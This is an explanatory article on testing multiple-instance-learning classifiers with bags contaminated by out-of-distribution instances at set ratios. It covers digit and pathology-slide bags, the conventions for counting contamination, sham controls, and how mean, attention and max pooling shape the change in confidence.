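# Testing whether models notice foreign instances mixed into a bag at known ratios

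## What is a contaminated-bag test, and what is it meant to show?

A contaminated-bag test checks machine-learning models that take in a set of items and give one answer for the whole set. Researchers call the set a bag and each item an instance. The tester starts with ordinary bags, replaces a known share of their instances with instances of a kind absent from the training data, and records any change in the model's confidence. Multiple instance learning (MIL) means training models on bags whose overall labels are known but whose individual instance labels are not.

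The idea of a bag of instances came from drug research. A molecule can take many shapes, and it has the desired effect if at least one of them binds to the target. An experimenter may know that a molecule works without knowing which shape binds. Here the molecule is the bag and its shapes are the instances.

### A bag of handwritten digits

The standard toy example comes from *Attention-based Deep Multiple Instance Learning* (Ilse, Tomczak and Welling, 2018), which builds bags from MNIST, a well-known collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. In the basic version, a bag holds about ten images and is positive if at least one of them is a 9, and negative otherwise. Ilse and colleagues chose 9 because it is easy to mistake for a 7 or a 4. During training, the model receives the images and the bag label, but isn't told which images are 9s.

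Behind this sits a rule about labels. Give every image a hidden label, 1 for a 9 and 0 for anything else. The bag's label is then the largest of the hidden labels:

Y = max(y₁, y₂, …, y_K)

where K is the number of images in the bag. A bag with one 9 gets a 1, and so does a bag with six. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) credits this "standard multi-instance assumption" to Foulds and Frank in 2010. The rule is lopsided: a negative label settles the matter for every image in the bag, while a positive label only guarantees that there is a 9 somewhere. Some newer work loosens it. *In-Context Multiple Instance Learning* (2026) mentions more general rules for the bag label, and models that let neighbouring instances depend on each other, as adjacent bits of tissue do. The digit bags keep to the maximum.

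In a typical MIL model, an encoder turns each image into a list of numbers, a pooling step merges the ten lists into one, and a classifier turns the merged list into a probability that the bag is positive. (Some models score each image first and pool the scores instead.) The order of the images makes no difference. Because the classifier receives only the merged list, a foreign image can affect the answer only after its list is merged with those of nine ordinary digits. The size of the effect depends on how the model pools.

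The best-known real-world bags are microscope slides. A scanned slide can contain billions of pixels, so pathologists' software cuts it into small patches, often thousands of them, and the slide's diagnosis serves as the label for the whole set. The main attraction is that nobody has to mark the tumour patch by patch. Liu and Ji (2024), in *Weakly-Supervised Residual Evidential Learning for Multi-Instance Uncertainty Estimation*, also list video analysis, including the detection of abnormal events. Ilse and colleagues add mammograms and CT scans of the lungs, where one label covers a whole volume of images.

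### What counts as foreign

Data are in-distribution (ID) if they come from the same source as the training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) if they come from a source the training data did not cover. For the digit model, MNIST digits held back from training are ID. Liu and Ji took their foreign images from Fashion-MNIST, which contains pictures of clothing, and KMNIST, which contains handwritten Japanese characters. Both collections use the same small greyscale format as MNIST.

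Clothing and Japanese characters are new content, or "semantic shift" in the literature, because no digit label fits them. A change of appearance is called "covariate shift". A 9 written with a much thicker pen may look unlike anything in the training set, but it is still a 9 and still makes its bag positive. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (Anthony, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes the difference in terms of probabilities. In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes while the relation between an input and its label stays the same. In semantic shift, classes appear that were not in the training data.

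Researchers also sort foreign data into near and far. In *Using Variational Autoencoders for Out of Distribution Detection*, Sáez-Maldonado, García and colleagues (2025) trained a model to find breast cancer metastases in lymph node slides. Prostate slides were far out-of-distribution (far-OOD) for this model because they came from a different organ. Lymph node slides with lymphoma were near-OOD because they showed the same tissue with a different disease.

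Near cases are not always harder to detect than far ones, although that is the usual assumption. Anthony and colleagues tested detectors on a classifier of skin lesions, using photographs with ink marks on the skin. One common detector was better at separating red-ink images from ordinary ones than black-ink images, with an AUROC 31.5% higher, even though the lesions are mostly reddish and red ink looks more like them. (AUROC is the chance that a random ID case gets a higher confidence score than a random OOD case, so 0.5 is guessing.) Detection seems to depend on the features the classifier has learned to use as well as on overall likeness.

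Even the border between ID and OOD is unclear. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) brightened ordinary test photographs step by step, and the classifier's accuracy fell from 94% on the originals to 80%, then 55%, then 38%. There is no good way to say at which step the pictures became foreign. A contaminated-bag test avoids this problem by counting an image as foreign if the tester took it from the foreign collection, however familiar it may look.

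### How a classifier can be confident about something new

Nothing in ordinary training makes a model unsure when it receives a picture of a shoe among its digits. The digit-bag model computes a raw score and converts it into a probability that the bag contains a 9. It has no output for "this is not a digit". With the usual conversion, a raw score of 4 becomes a probability of 98%, whatever picture produced it.

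*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) makes the argument with a classifier for cats and dogs. Training rewards the classifier only for learning features that distinguish cats from dogs. If an airplane has some of the features that mark a dog, the classifier may label it a dog with high confidence, even though an airplane looks like neither animal. The digit model has likewise learned something like "a loop on top of a stem", and a handbag could conceivably have that shape.

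Li and colleagues argue that uncertainty about the label is separate from uncertainty about where the input came from. A familiar input can also have an uncertain label. For example, a sloppy 4 with its top nearly closed should get an uncertain label from the digit model, even though it is an ordinary MNIST image. On the 14 image classifiers they measured, scores based on label uncertainty missed more than 60% of foreign images on average when the threshold was set to accept 95% of familiar ones.

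*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (2018) gives a mathematical version of the worry. It covers ReLU networks, a very common type whose output is built from straight-line pieces. As an input moves further from the training data in one direction, it eventually stays on a single piece. From then on, the gap between the raw scores generally grows in proportion to the distance, and the probability of the winning class approaches 100%.

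Networks can behave in nearly the opposite way on the kinds of foreign images people actually feed them. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found across eight datasets that as inputs became less like the training data, predictions drifted towards one constant answer, close to the best guess a model could make without using the input. For a digit model trained on equal numbers of positive and negative bags, that guess would be 50%. Kang and colleagues attributed the drift to foreign inputs producing smaller activations in the later layers, so the network's fixed constants determined the output. They also found exceptions, including images deliberately altered to mislead the network.

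The two results conflict less than they seem to. The 2018 proof concerns inputs at extreme distances, and few real pictures are that far out. The average can also drift even when many individual foreign images still get confident answers, and Li and colleagues counted those images. But neither result predicts much about a shoe in a bag of digits, because the shoe's signal first has to pass through the pooling step, so that case has to be tested directly.

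### The test itself

The tester trains a model on ordinary digit bags only, then leaves it unchanged. The tester then makes test bags from digits that the model did not train on, and replaces random images in each bag with foreign ones, such as pictures of clothing, until the foreign images make up a chosen share of the bag. This share is the contamination ratio, r. At r = 0.3, three images in a bag of ten are clothing. The tester computes a confidence score from the model's output for each bag, and the scores of all bags at that ratio form a distribution. Repeating this at several ratios, usually from 0 (untouched) to 1 (all clothing), gives a ratio sweep. Liu and Ji ran the test in this form.

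Much of the work on foreign data in MIL covers only the far end of that range. In *On the detection of Out-Of-Distribution samples in Multiple Instance Learning*, Le Bescond, Vakalopoulou and colleagues (2023) built what they describe as the first benchmark of this kind, and every foreign bag in it consisted entirely of foreign images. This fairly imitates one kind of accident, where somebody loads a prostate slide into software meant for lymph nodes.

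Other accidents affect less of the bag, and often most of it still resembles the training data. Sáez-Maldonado and colleagues describe slides with a stray scrap of other tissue, a second tumour of a type that training did not cover, or blood, folds or blurred areas. If a slide yields 10,000 patches and a fold spoils 50 of them, the contamination ratio r is 0.005, and a good result at r = 1 is weak evidence about performance at that ratio.

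A study of single images hints at how much the foreign share can matter. When Anthony and colleagues tested skin photographs containing colour charts, they kept only charts that covered less than a tenth of the picture. Larger charts were easy to detect whatever their colour, so including them would have hidden the effect under study. A bag made wholly of clothing is rather like a photograph filled by a colour chart. It also lacks the ordinary digits of a mixed bag, where one clear 9 may be enough to produce a confident "positive" and a shoe may make hardly any difference.

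### Three questions that are easy to run together

A ratio sweep most directly measures whether a model's confidence falls as the ratio r of foreign instances rises. The tester compares the scores at r = 0 with those at higher ratios and looks for a downward shift. This comparison needs no threshold, and a small but consistent drop over a thousand bags is enough to show that confidence falls.

A small drop in average confidence may be of little use for flagging contaminated bags with a threshold. Suppose, with invented numbers, that clean bags have an average confidence of 0.93 and 5% of them score below 0.70. An operator who sets the alarm at 0.70 accepts a 5% false-alarm rate. At r = 0.2, the average falls to 0.88 and 9% of bags score below 0.70, so the alarm misses 91% of contaminated bags.

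The presence of foreign images in a bag does not determine whether the model's label for the bag is wrong. Guérin and colleagues make the same distinction for single images. Some of their brightened photographs were foreign by any reasonable standard and still got the right label, while some unaltered ones got the wrong label. A monitor that checks only for foreignness would reject those correct answers and accept the wrong ones. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) similarly criticizes researchers for saying they want to catch a classifier's mistakes, then grading their methods on an "outlier" label that has nothing to do with whether the classifier was mistaken.

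A model can also get better at one of these tasks and worse at another. In *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, Li, Sha and colleagues (2026) trained the same network in two ways on a set of everyday photographs. The version trained on pictures with pieces of other pictures pasted in was better at detecting foreign images, in this case handwritten digits, but its confidence was a poorer guide to its mistakes on familiar images. They propose using two scores, each with its own threshold, the first to judge whether the input is familiar and the second to judge whether the model's label can be trusted.

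In that scheme, any foreign input that gets past both thresholds counts as a failure. This is hard to dispute for a single picture of an unknown class, since every available label is wrong. But for a bag with eight ordinary digits, a shoe and a clear 9, "positive" is still the right answer despite the shoe. Whether the alarm should go off depends on its purpose. A laboratory checking the quality of its slides would want to know about stray tissue even when the diagnosis is correct, but someone who only wants to catch wrong diagnoses might consider the same alarm a nuisance.

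The swap can also change the bag's correct label. If a bag of ten contains a single 9 and the tester replaces three images at random, there is a 30% chance that the 9 is replaced. If it is, the bag becomes negative, and a model that confidently answers "negative" is correct. A tester who keeps the old label will score that answer as a mistake.

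## How is a bag contaminated at a known ratio?

A ratio sweep starts from ordinary bags, and how a tester builds them affects how often a swap removes the evidence for a bag's label. The usual recipe for digit bags comes from Ilse and colleagues, who drew each bag's size from a normal distribution, rounded it to the nearest whole number and filled the bag with that many MNIST images. With a mean of 10 and a variance of 2, nearly every bag holds between 7 and 13 images. Other versions had means of 50 and 100. All 1,000 test bags contained only images from MNIST's test set, none of which had appeared in training.

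That recipe doesn't specify how many 9s a positive bag contains. Ten digits picked at random include at least one 9 about 65% of the time, and a hundred digits almost always do, so a tester who wants a fair number of negative bags has to create them deliberately. Liu and Ji generated positive and negative bags in turn. They let the share of 9s in a positive bag vary roughly evenly between 0 and 1, which gives about five 9s in an average positive bag of ten. Le Bescond and colleagues, whose target digit was 5, kept the share between 1% and 40%. This difference matters a good deal once half of the bag is removed.

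### The procedure

For a test that replaces instances, the steps are:

1. Draw an ordinary test bag. Note its size K, its label and, where known, which of its instances are positive.
2. Fix the contamination ratio r.
3. Multiply r by K and round the result to a whole number, m. This is the number of foreign instances.
4. Choose m positions in the bag at random, giving every position the same chance and never choosing one twice.
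5. Draw m instances from the foreign collection, convert them to the format of the others (the same image size, for example) and put them in the chosen positions.
6. Run the unchanged model on the bag. Record its confidence score along with r, m, K, the original label and the number of positive instances still in the bag.

The tester repeats this for every bag and every ratio. Liu and Ji mention no rule that spares the 9s.

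The last item in step 6 is easy to leave out, but without it nobody can later separate the bags that kept a 9 from those that lost their only 9. For digit bags, this item needs no extra labeling because MNIST labels every image.

### Replacing and appending

Replacing original instances with foreign ones keeps the bag at its original size, so a model trained on bags of about ten images never has to handle one of twenty. But it also removes some of the original content. The alternative is to append the foreign instances and remove nothing. Irmakci, Nateghi and colleagues (2023) did this with microscope slides in *Tissue contamination challenges the credibility of machine learning models*, and they point out that it leaves the original diagnostic information intact.

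The two methods come with different percentages, which makes published figures easy to misread. Irmakci and colleagues use "10%" to mean 10 foreign patches added for every 100 patches from the patient. The finished bag has 110 patches, so the foreign share is 10/110, or 9.1%. In general, c foreign instances per 100 original ones give

r = c / (100 + c)

| Foreign instances added per 100 originals (c) | Share of the finished bag (r) |
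|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% |
| 10 | 9.1% |
| 20 | 16.7% |
| 50 | 33.3% |
| 70 | 41.2% |
| 100 | 50.0% |
| 900 | 90.0% |

The gap between the two conventions hardly matters at low ratios, but it does at high ones. In the appending convention, "100%" means that half the bag is foreign, while r = 1 means that the whole bag is foreign, which appending cannot produce. Plotting both kinds of result on one axis without converting would make the model in the appending study look more robust to contamination than it is, since its "70%" bags are only 41% foreign.

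Statisticians face a similar choice when they define the breakdown point of an estimate, which is the smallest share of bad data that can push the estimate beyond any bound. Zuo (2020), in *Finite sample breakdown point of multivariate regression depth median*, gives two versions that go back to Donoho and Huber in 1983. In the first, m bad values are added to n good ones, and the bad share is m/(n + m). In the second, m of the n good values are replaced, and the share is m/n. A single bad value is enough to break an ordinary average, so its breakdown point is 1/(n + 1) in the first version and 1/n in the second. *On (in)consistency of M-estimators under contamination* (2025) uses the version with added values and, like r, measures bad values as a share of the finished sample.

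Some statisticians favour adding contaminating points to the data, and others prefer replacing existing points because they find it simpler and more realistic. Zuo thinks the choice is unimportant in many cases, because formulas connect the two versions. The choice matters more with bags of digits. A statistician can often treat data points as interchangeable, so losing three of them reduces precision only slightly. But in a bag with a single 9, the label depends entirely on that image, and no formula can convert the result of a test that may have removed the 9 into the result of a test that kept it.

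Appending foreign instances also enlarges the bag. To reach a ratio r from n original instances, the tester has to add rn/(1 − r) foreign ones. For a bag of ten, that means 10 additions at r = 0.5 and 90 at r = 0.9. In the second case, a model trained on bags of about ten images receives a bag of a hundred, and the size alone could change its confidence. If the model averages its instances, for example, a single 9 that made up a tenth of the average now makes up a hundredth, and adding ninety ordinary 3s would have reduced its share just as much as adding ninety shoes.

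Adding patches is less likely to make a slide's bag unusually large, because slide bags already vary widely in size. *ReMix* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) reports that bags in Camelyon16, a public collection of lymph node slides, have around 8,000 patches on average, and the largest has more than 50,000. Doubling an average bag to about 16,000 patches keeps it well within that range.

### Rounding and random counts

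A bag of ten allows only ratios in steps of 0.1, so a target of 0.25 has to become 0.2 or 0.3, and a ratio of 0.005 can't be tested. Bag sizes also vary, so the true share of foreign images differs between bags with the same nominal ratio. At r = 0.1, a bag of seven and a bag of thirteen each get one foreign image, which is 14% of the first and 8% of the second.

Some programs drop the decimals instead of rounding, which can do more harm because 0.1 × 9 = 0.9 becomes 0. With the bag sizes of Ilse and colleagues, about 36% of bags have nine images or fewer, so that share of the bags labelled "r = 0.1" would contain no foreign images. The recorded values of m would reveal the mistake.

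Another way to contaminate a bag is to leave the count to chance. The tester goes through the bag and replaces each instance with some fixed probability, written ε. This matches Huber's contamination model, a standard tool in robust statistics, which treats the data as coming from the mixture

(1 − ε)P + εQ

where P is the ordinary source and Q the foreign one. *Robust Covariance and Scatter Matrix Estimation under Huber's Contamination Model* (2015) uses this form to study how far a given share of outliers can shift an estimate.

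Random counts give the right foreign share on average, but the share varies widely between small bags. With ten instances and ε = 0.1, 35% of bags (0.9¹⁰) have no foreign instances, 39% have exactly one, 19% have two, and 7% have three or more. If the scores of all these bags are plotted as "10% contamination", over a third of them come from clean bags, and the model will seem to ignore foreign images in bags that contain none.

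The problem nearly disappears on slides because they contain so many patches. Liu and Ji obtained an average of 11,753 per slide from Camelyon16. At that size, ε = 0.1 practically always produces a true share between 9% and 11%. Random counts may even be better for imitating accidental contamination, which doesn't occur at preset ratios. For a sweep over small bags, though, it makes more sense to fix the count, or at least to sort the bags afterwards by the count they actually received.

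### How replacement removes evidence

The 30% chance of losing a lone 9 from a bag of ten at r = 0.3 is one case of a general formula. If a bag of K instances has p positive ones and the tester replaces m at random, the chance of losing all the positives is

P(all lost) = [m(m − 1)…(m − p + 1)] / [K(K − 1)…(K − p + 1)]

Replacing half of a bag of ten instances removes a single positive instance with probability 5/10, or 0.5. If the bag has two positives, the probability of removing both is 5/10 × 4/9, or 0.22. The second factor is 4/9 because, once the first positive is in one of the five replaced positions, four of the other nine positions are also replaced. The table gives the chance of losing every positive instance at other ratios.

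| r | 1 positive in the bag | 2 positives | 3 positives | 5 positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.22 | 0.08 | 0.004 |
| 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.47 | 0.29 | 0.08 |
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.50 |

The share of positive bags that lose all their 9s depends on how the bags are built. If a tester fills bags of ten with random digits and keeps those that contain a 9, most have only one, and 37% of the positive bags lose all their 9s at r = 0.5. The figure is 21% if the number of positive instances is equally likely to be anything from one to four, roughly as in the bags of Le Bescond and colleagues, and 8% if it is equally likely to be anything from one to ten, roughly as in those of Liu and Ji. The larger number of 9s in Liu and Ji's bags therefore protects them fairly well at middle ratios but not at high ones, since 45% of positive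 bags lose every 9 at r = 0.9.

The effect of this on confidence is hard to predict. A bag that goes from three 9s to one is still positive, but the model's confidence may drop from 99% to 90%, which looks just like a reaction to the clothing. If a bag loses all its 9s, the model may predict "negative" as confidently as it predicted "positive" before. In negative bags, the swap can remove a sloppy 4 that was lowering the model's confidence, so confidence may go up. Average confidence could therefore fall entirely because of lost evidence, or stay flat even though the model is responding to the foreign images.

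There is some direct evidence that removing instances can lower performance even when nothing foreign is added. Chraki, Marza and colleagues (2026), in *CAR-MIL*, took breast cancer slides and removed the patches to which a model gave the most weight. Performance fell for a standard model and fell more steeply for their own. Removing the same number of patches at random would presumably hurt less, because they deliberately removed the most influential ones.

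The damage can be worse when the label depends on a combination of instances. Chraki and colleagues also worked with digit bags that count as positive if they contain two consecutive digits between 0 and 4, such as a 2 and a 3. If a bag of ten has one such pair and the tester replaces half of the bag, there is a 78% chance of losing at least one of the two digits, which breaks the pair. Under the basic rule, where a single 9 is enough, a bag with two 9s has only a 22% chance of losing both.

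It seems better to choose positions from the whole bag, even if this replaces positive instances, and measure how much of the change comes from losing them. Replacing only the other instances would keep the label fixed, but a bag with seven 9s in ten couldn't go beyond r = 0.3. Only bags with few 9s would reach the higher ratios, so the two ends of the sweep would contain different kinds of bags. On most slides, the positives can't be spared anyway because nobody has marked which patches are positive.

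### Separating lost evidence from novelty

A sham replacement separates the effect of adding clothing from the effect of losing 9s. The tester takes the same bag and replaces the same positions with fresh MNIST test digits other than 9. The sham bag then lacks the same 9s as the contaminated bag but contains nothing foreign. Suppose, with invented numbers, that positive bags have an average confidence of 0.93 when untouched, 0.84 when half of each bag is clothing, and 0.86 when half is fresh digits. Confidence fell by 0.09 in the contaminated bags and by 0.07 in the sham bags, so only the remaining 0.02 can count as a response to clothing. Without the sham, a reader would probably attribute the whole 0.09 drop to the model noticing the clothing.

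A test that appends foreign instances also needs a sham version, which appends the same number of ordinary negative instances instead. Both bags are then the same size, and a lone 9 makes up the same fraction of each, so bag size can't explain a difference between the results.

Under the lopsided label rule, every patch on a negative slide is negative, so the tester can use these patches as sham material without a pathologist marking them. But slides differ in staining, so a patch from another slide may itself be slightly unfamiliar. Yang and colleagues developed a training method that offers a partial remedy. They represented each slide by a few typical feature vectors (the lists of numbers that an encoder produces) and replaced some of these with the most similar vectors from another slide of the same class, to vary the training data without changing the label. Across two collections and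 two models, training with these replacements changed accuracy by less than one percentage point compared with the same method without them, which is weak evidence that the replacements mostly preserved the labels. For a sham, a tester could use the same closest-match search but take the replacements from negative slides.

Replacing each digit with another example of the same digit, such as a 9 with a different 9, also checks the procedure. Average confidence should stay the same. If it drops, something in the procedure is wrong. For instance, the new images may have skipped a brightness adjustment that the others received.

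Negative bags have no 9s to lose, so reporting them separately from positive bags shows whether confidence drops even when no 9s are lost. It also reveals opposite changes that an overall average would hide. If average confidence falls from 0.95 to 0.85 on positive bags and rises from 0.85 to 0.95 on an equal number of negative bags, the overall average stays at 0.90 and the model appears not to have reacted.

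Separate curves for originally positive and originally negative bags also help test the code. At r = 1, every original image has been replaced, so the bag's original label can't matter. The two groups should have the same score distribution, apart from chance and any difference in bag size. If they don't, some of the original images are probably still in the bags.

### Chance, foreign sources and the point of insertion

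Nested contamination uses the same starting bags at every ratio in a sweep. For each bag, the tester puts the positions in a random order once, pairs each position with a foreign image, and keeps that list fixed. In a bag of ten images, the tester replaces the image at the first listed position for r = 0.1, the images at the first two for r = 0.2, and so on, so each bag differs from the previous one by a single image. Making a new set of bags for each ratio is simpler, but part of the difference between r = 0.2 and r = 0.3 would then come from having different bags.

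Nesting the bags can make comparisons between ratios much more precise. Suppose confidence varies between bags with a standard deviation of 0.10, but the change caused by one more foreign image varies with a standard deviation of only 0.02. With 1,000 separate bags at each ratio, the difference between two neighbouring averages has a standard error of about 0.0045. With nested bags, it is about 0.0006. Nesting also lets the tester follow each bag through the whole sweep, which can show whether a 0.05 fall in the average came from a small loss of confidence on every bag or a loss of 0.5 on one bag in ten. However, one unlucky order affects a bag at every ratio, so the tester should repeat the sweep with several orders.

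A careful test repeats both the random draws of foreign instances and the training, because chance in either can change the result. Irmakci and colleagues repeated random draws of foreign patches, ten times in some experiments, which shows whether a result depends on the patches drawn. Liu and Ji trained each model five times from different seeds, the numbers that start a random generator. For one of the methods they compared, the AUROC on bags made wholly of clothing averaged 0.81 with a standard deviation of 0.12, so a single training run could have made that method look excellent or mediocre.

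Using several foreign sources guards against a result that holds for only one of them. In the benchmark of Le Bescond and colleagues, a detector called DICE, which ignores some of the weights in the classifier's last layer, had an AUROC of 0.99 on bags of clothing and 0.64 on bags of Japanese characters. A detector that measures the distance to the nearest training bags had 0.62 on clothing and 0.87 on characters, so which detector did better depended on the collection. Those bags were wholly foreign, but there is little reason to expect the choice of source to matter less for mixed bags.

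The foreign material should also differ from the ordinary material only in content, as far as possible. Irmakci and colleagues scanned their foreign slides on the same type of scanner and at the same magnification as the placenta slides that received the foreign patches, so a difference in equipment could not explain the model's response. They also checked that the foreign slides were not contaminated. Resizing foreign pictures, as Liu and Ji had to do with some of theirs, can blur them. Shrinking and re-enlarging a few ordinary images would show whether the model reacts to blur alone.

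The tester can insert foreign instances as images or as feature vectors. Digit models usually learn their encoder during training, and the tester inserts images. Slide models often use a fixed encoder, so the stored bag is already a set of vectors, and Irmakci and colleagues appended vectors to it. If the encoder handles every patch separately and its weights stay fixed, encoding a foreign patch before or after insertion gives the same bag, so the tester can insert vectors and save a lot of computing.

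Inserting foreign feature vectors into a bag can give different results from adding foreign tissue to the slide image when earlier steps work on the whole slide. Software that looks for tissue might discard a stray scrap, and colour correction based on the slide's average might alter it, but a vector inserted later bypasses both steps. Inserting vectors also produces no patches that straddle the edge between the patient's tissue and the scrap. A tester can check whether this matters by contaminating a few slides both ways and comparing the scores. If the scores differ, the foreign material has to go into the slide image before any processing.

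## How much should confidence change as the foreign share grows?

How confidence should change as the foreign share grows depends on how the model pools instances, and in some cases it should rise. Confidence here means the probability of the predicted label, which is at least 50% when there are two labels. Even a detector built to look for foreign images can miss them, because one odd image in ten, or a hundred mildly odd patches in ten thousand, may not stand out from ordinary variation.

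### Mean pooling

Mean pooling averages the encoder's lists of numbers for the K images in a bag, h₁ to h_K:

z = (h₁ + h₂ + … + h_K) / K

A linear classifier multiplies each number in z by a fixed weight, then adds up the results and a constant. Weighting first and averaging afterwards would give the same total, so the bag's raw score is simply the average of the scores its images would get one by one. If ordinary images average s_ID and foreign images average s_F, a bag with contamination ratio r has an expected score of

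s(r) = (1 − r)·s_ID + r·s_F

In this invented example, the images in a negative bag average −4, which makes the model 98% confident in "negative". The table gives the model's confidence after a tester replaces a share r of the images with foreign ones that average +2, 0 or −6.

| r | Foreign images average +2 | Foreign images average 0 | Foreign images average −6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.2% | 98.2% | 98.2% |
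| 0.1 | 96.8% | 97.3% | 98.5% |
| 0.3 | 90.0% | 94.3% | 99.0% |
| 0.5 | 73.1% | 88.1% | 99.3% |
| 2/3 | 50.0% | 79.1% | 99.5% |
| 0.9 | 80.2% | 59.9% | 99.7% |
| 1 | 88.1% | 50.0% | 99.8% |

When foreign images average +2, the score is −4 + 6r, which reaches zero at r = 2/3, where confidence hits its minimum of 50%. Beyond that point the label changes to "positive" and confidence climbs again, reaching 88% for a bag of only foreign images. A tester who tried only r = 0.5 and r = 1 would therefore see confidence rise. When foreign images average −6, meaning they have even fewer features of a 9 than ordinary digits do, confidence rises throughout the sweep. Confidence falls throughout the sweep only if the foreign average lies between −4 and 0.

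The same clothing can have opposite effects on positive and negative bags. If a positive bag averages +4 and the clothing −6, the score is 4 − 10r. Confidence falls to 50% at r = 0.4 and then rises to nearly 100%, now for "negative". Whenever the two averages have opposite signs, the low point is at

r = |s_ID| / (|s_ID| + |s_F|)

A plot of real averages would show a shallower dip, because the bags' scores don't all reach zero at the same ratio. If scores at the low point vary between bags with a standard deviation of 1, average confidence there is about 67%.

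Foreign scores may also be larger than these. Under mean pooling, a single 9 in a bag with nine other digits that each score −4 has to score above 36 to make the bag positive, so training favours very high scores for anything with the features of a 9. A shoe with a few of those features might score 15. Replacing one digit with that shoe in a negative bag of ten would raise the bag's score from −4 to −2.1 and lower the model's confidence that the bag is negative from 98% to 89%.

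### Attention pooling

Attention pooling uses a weighted average, so that a few important images can count for more than the rest. In the version by Ilse and colleagues, a small network computes an attention score e_k for each image and converts the scores into weights:

e_k = uᵀ tanh(V h_k)

a_k = exp(e_k) / [exp(e₁) + … + exp(e_K)]

z = a₁h₁ + a₂h₂ + … + a_K h_K

Here V is a learned table of numbers, u is a learned list, and tanh maps any number into the range from −1 to 1. The exponential makes every weight positive, and the division makes the weights sum to 1.

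Let each foreign image have w times the weight of an ordinary one. The bag holds rK foreign images with a combined weight of w·rK, and (1 − r)K ordinary images with a combined weight of (1 − r)K. The foreign share of the attention is therefore

A = rw / (rw + 1 − r)

With r = 0.1 and w = 9, A is 0.9/1.8, or one half, so one image in ten has as much influence as the other nine together. With w = 0.1, the same image gets about 1% of the attention and hardly affects the answer.

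| r | A if w = 0.1 | A if w = 1 | A if w = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.1% | 1% | 8% |
| 0.1 | 1% | 10% | 50% |
| 0.3 | 4% | 30% | 79% |
| 0.5 | 9% | 50% | 90% |
| 0.9 | 47% | 90% | 99% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

With a linear classifier, A replaces r in the mean-pooling formula, which changes the ratio at which confidence is lowest. In the example with scores of −4 and +2, confidence is lowest when the foreign share of attention reaches 2/3. This happens at r = 0.18 if w = 9, but at r = 0.95 if w = 0.1. Two models with the same classifier could therefore be least confident at opposite ends of the sweep when given the same clothing.

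Training doesn't determine w for clothing, because the attention network receives no clothing during training. A gap of only 2.2 between two attention scores gives w = 9. The tanh limits w, since no attention score can exceed the sum of the absolute values in u, but the limit is high. If u holds 64 numbers of size 0.05, w can reach about 600. A tester therefore has to measure w, as Irmakci and colleagues did on real slides.

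Ordinary digits don't all get the same weight either. If the only 9 in a positive bag of ten has a weight of 20 before normalization and every other digit has a weight of 1, the 9 gets 20/29, or 69%, of the attention. If three of the other digits are replaced with pieces of clothing that each have a weight of 0.1, the 9's share rises to 76%, and the model may become more confident even though 30% of the bag is foreign. If each piece of clothing has a weight of 9 instead, the 9's share drops to 38%.

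The last row of the table shows why tests that use only wholly foreign bags can mislead. The attention weights must sum to 1, so when a bag contains only clothing, all the attention goes to clothing, however small w is. Even a model that almost ignores clothing at r = 0.5 will therefore base its entire answer on it at r = 1.

### Max pooling

In its simplest form, max pooling scores each instance and uses the highest score as the bag's score. Foreign instances then affect the bag's score only if at least one scores higher than all the ordinary ones, which depends more on the number of foreign instances than on their share.

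If each foreign instance independently has a 5% chance of scoring high enough to turn a negative bag positive, the chance that at least one of m foreign instances does so is 1 − 0.95ᵐ. A bag of ten at r = 0.5 has five foreign instances, which gives 23%. A slide with 11,753 patches at r = 0.01 has about 118, which gives 99.8%. The slide is far more likely to turn positive even though its foreign share is fifty times smaller. Training on negative slides makes such high scores very rare among ordinary patches, but it doesn't limit how often foreign tissue gets them.

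Adding foreign instances to a bag can raise its highest score but not lower it. A negative bag can therefore lose confidence or flip, while a positive bag can only gain confidence or stay as it is. Once one foreign instance has the highest score, adding more usually changes nothing, so a single bag's confidence tends to move in a few sudden jumps as the foreign share grows. The average over many bags looks smooth only because these jumps happen at different ratios.

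Max pooling can also work on the encoder's lists. It then takes the largest value in the bag separately for each position in the list:

z_j = max(h₁ⱼ, h₂ⱼ, …, h_Kⱼ)

The merged list may combine one number from an image of a shoe with another from an image of a 3, and so describe something unlike any image in the bag. The classifier can give some positions negative weights, so a foreign instance can raise or lower the score.

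### Does theory predict a fall?

With mean, max or attention pooling, confidence can rise, depending on how the classifier scores foreign images. The theory of overconfidence far from the training data also allows this. The proof in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* covers networks with average or max pooling, so it applies to many MIL models if all the images in a bag are treated as one long input. The proof doesn't cover attention pooling, but a short calculation gives a similar result. As a foreign image's features grow, tanh levels off and the image's attention weight settles at a fixed value above zero. That weight multiplies features that keep growing, so with a linear classifier the bag's score generally grows without limit. A large bag only delays this, since one image among 10,000 needs features about a thousand times larger to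 have the same effect as one among ten.

The proof doesn't strictly apply to images, since pixel values have an upper limit. An experiment in the same work tested how much this matters by scaling up the pixel values of random noise images until a digit classifier was 99.9% confident. This typically took a factor of only 1.5. After the values were cut back to the permitted range, confidence still exceeded 95% for 98.7% of the images.

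Foreign pictures of real things had a milder effect. The digit classifier's average confidence was 99% on digits, 82% on handwritten letters, 65% on clothing and 49% on greyscale photographs. These figures are consistent with the drift towards a constant answer that Kang and colleagues found. In their explanation, later layers respond mainly to the feature directions common among training images, and the features of foreign images point partly in other directions, so each layer passes on less of them. In a bag, such images would have scores near zero, and confidence would decline steadily as the foreign share grows, as in the middle column of the first table. However, Kang and colleagues mostly studied familiar classes with a changed appearance, so their explanation may not extend to new classes such as clothing.

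An image with weak features can still get substantial attention. If its features are close to zero, so is its attention score, which makes its weight before normalization about exp(0) = 1. A model may well have learned to give ordinary non-9s a score of −2, which corresponds to a weight of about 0.14. A shoe with almost no features would then get about seven times as much attention as an ordinary 3.

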